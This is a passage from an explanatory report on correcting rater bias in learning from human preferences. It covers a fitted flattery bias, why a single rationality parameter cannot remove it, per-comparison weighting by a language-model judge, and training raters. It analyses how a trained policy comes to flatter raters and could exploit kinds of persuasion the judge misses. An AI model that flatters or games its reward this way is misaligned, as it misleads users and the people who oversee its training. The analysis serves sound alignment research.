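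About 350 votes on pairs of equally accurate answers are enough to estimate a flattery bias of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.14, so getting enough votes is probably not the main difficulty. The greater risk is that the bias is larger for opinions than for the factual questions used to measure it. If it is 2.0 for opinions, correcting by 1.5 leaves a bias of 0.5, which multiplies the odds of flattery by about 12 at k = 5. A precise estimate is also just as useful to someone who wants to exploit the raters, as the experiments with adversaries trained on human choices showed.

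### Why a single β cannot remove the incentive

Lowering β for all raters to account for their unreliability does not correct a bias they share. When raters choose B 67% of the time, the Boltzmann model requires β × (B's score − A's score) to equal 0.7, so B's score comes out higher than A's for any positive β.

| Assumed β | B's fitted lead | B's share after training at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | More than 99.9% |
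| 1 | 0.7 | 97% |
| 3 | 0.23 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 59% |

The last column assumes that the policy starts evenly split between A and B. Lowering β makes the problem worse, because fitting the same votes then requires a larger gap. Raising β shrinks every gap by the same factor, which amounts to training less. B's share stays at or above its initial 50% in every case, although unbiased ratings would have reduced it to 2%. A negative β would put A ahead of B, but it would also reverse every comparison the raters got right.

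This is compatible with the advice from Ghosal and colleagues to set β too low rather than too high, because they chose between candidate rewards of fixed size. The scores could not grow or shrink to compensate for a wrong β, so a lower β only made the developer less confident.

### A separate β for each comparison

Horter and colleagues avoid this limit by giving each comparison its own β, with a language model as the judge of bias. If D is the judge's estimate of the probability that a choice reflects a bias, then

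β = σ(s × (t − D))

where t is a threshold and s controls how sharply β falls once D passes it. A choice that looks sound gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near 0.

Having a judge assign each choice its own β can reverse a ranking that a single β cannot. Suppose three quarters of the recorded choices favour the biased answer and one quarter favour the sound one. When the two scores are equal, each choice pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's in proportion to its β. The sound answer therefore ends up with the higher score if the choices favouring it have, on average, more than three times the β of those favouring the biased answer. The judge must take into account which answer the rater chose. If β depended only on the question, both kinds of choice would get the same β and the biased answer would still score higher.

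The result is no longer strictly a rater model, because its probabilities for the two choices need not add up to 1. If the sound answer leads by 1 point, and choices for it get a β of 0.9 while choices against it get 0.2, the formula gives probabilities of 71% and 45%, which add up to 116%. The method is better understood as a way to weight each vote.

Horter and colleagues tested it on questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. Each question had one correct answer and one that reflected the bias. They varied how many of the simulated labels favoured the biased answer. Before training on these labels, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

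| Biased labels for each sound label | Fixed β | β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a separate β for each comparison, the model was more accurate after training than before, even when most of its labels were wrong. It also did about as well as before on a test of common misconceptions, so the correction did not seem to damage its other abilities. A second language model improved too, from 45.8% to 60.0%.

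The method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge gives biased choices a β of 0.1 and sound ones 0.9, but swaps them when it is wrong. With three biased labels for every sound one, it must be right more than 81% of the time to put the sound answer ahead, and with five, 92% of the time. These thresholds depend on the values chosen for β, but the results follow a similar pattern. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, and barely changed for those it recognised worst.

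Horter and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's estimates. Even when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%, the changes to β still did more good than harm by their measure. But they calculated this from the β values without training new models, and a slight net benefit is not enough to overturn a three-to-one majority.

Real ratings would be harder to correct than those in these tests, where every bias was identified in advance and every question had a correct answer. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to check the judge, and reversed its verdicts for any bias where it consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A developer would have no such examples for a bias that nobody had thought of, and would find them hard to produce for a preference such as warmth, which may be a bias in one task and a value in another.

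The judge is also a new target for optimisation. Like the penalty for agreement, the method removes the incentive only for biases its detector detects. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the results do not show what a policy would do if it could gain by finding a kind of persuasion the judge missed.

### Changing the raters instead of the model

A developer can also help people rate in the way the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with a simple driving game. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. The researchers taught participants these rewards and then asked them to compare short stretches of driving.

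People can judge such a stretch in at least two ways. They can add up the points it earned, which the paper calls partial return, or consider how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones, which the paper calls regret. A car that collects a coin while driving away from the destination can do better on partial return but worse on regret. Most learning algorithms assume people judge by partial return, but earlier research had found that people's choices fit regret better.

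The paper reports three main experiments, each of which tried to move people towards one measure or the other.

- In the first, participants saw the partial return or regret of each stretch on the screen. Their choices moved significantly towards whichever measure they saw, and the rewards learned from those choices more often led to near-optimal driving. There were about 40 people in each group.
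- In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the measures before they began. With 10 people in each group, the training significantly changed choices in both cases. It improved the learned rewards for regret but made them worse for partial return.
- In the third, only the question changed. Some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" With nine people in each group, only the first wording had a significant effect on choices, and it was small. Both wordings led to better learned rewards.

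The first experiment is a proof of concept, because a developer who could display the true regret would already know the reward. The other two are practical, but their effects were less dependable in follow-up tests. Participants who had learned partial return on the driving game continued to use it when they rated a different game, but those who had learned regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was too tiring. In a version of the driving game with random tunnels, one question moved people significantly towards a measure the researchers had not intended.

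None of these experiments tried to reduce a cognitive bias. Partial return and regret are both reasonable ways to judge driving, and someone could follow either one perfectly and still prefer flattery. For a chatbot that gives single answers, the difference between the two measures largely disappears. The paper does show that training and wording can change how people express a preference when the reward they have learned stays the same, and it suggests that similar methods might work for other assumptions about raters.

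For flattery, the equivalent would be to train raters to check claims before they consider tone, or to ask them which answer is more accurate instead of which is better. If this lowered the bias from 1.5 points to 0.5, raters would choose the flattering answer 43% of the time instead of 67%, and a standard reward model would score the careful answer higher without any correction. Training raters would reduce the bias itself, which a better rater model doesn't do, so the policy would have less to exploit. But half a point of bias would still multiply the odds of flattery by 12 at k = 5. Training could also teach raters to prefer what the developer prefers, and long instructions could tire them. To check the effect of training, a developer could give trained and untrained raters the same answers with known errors, including answers from a policy that has already learned to flatter.
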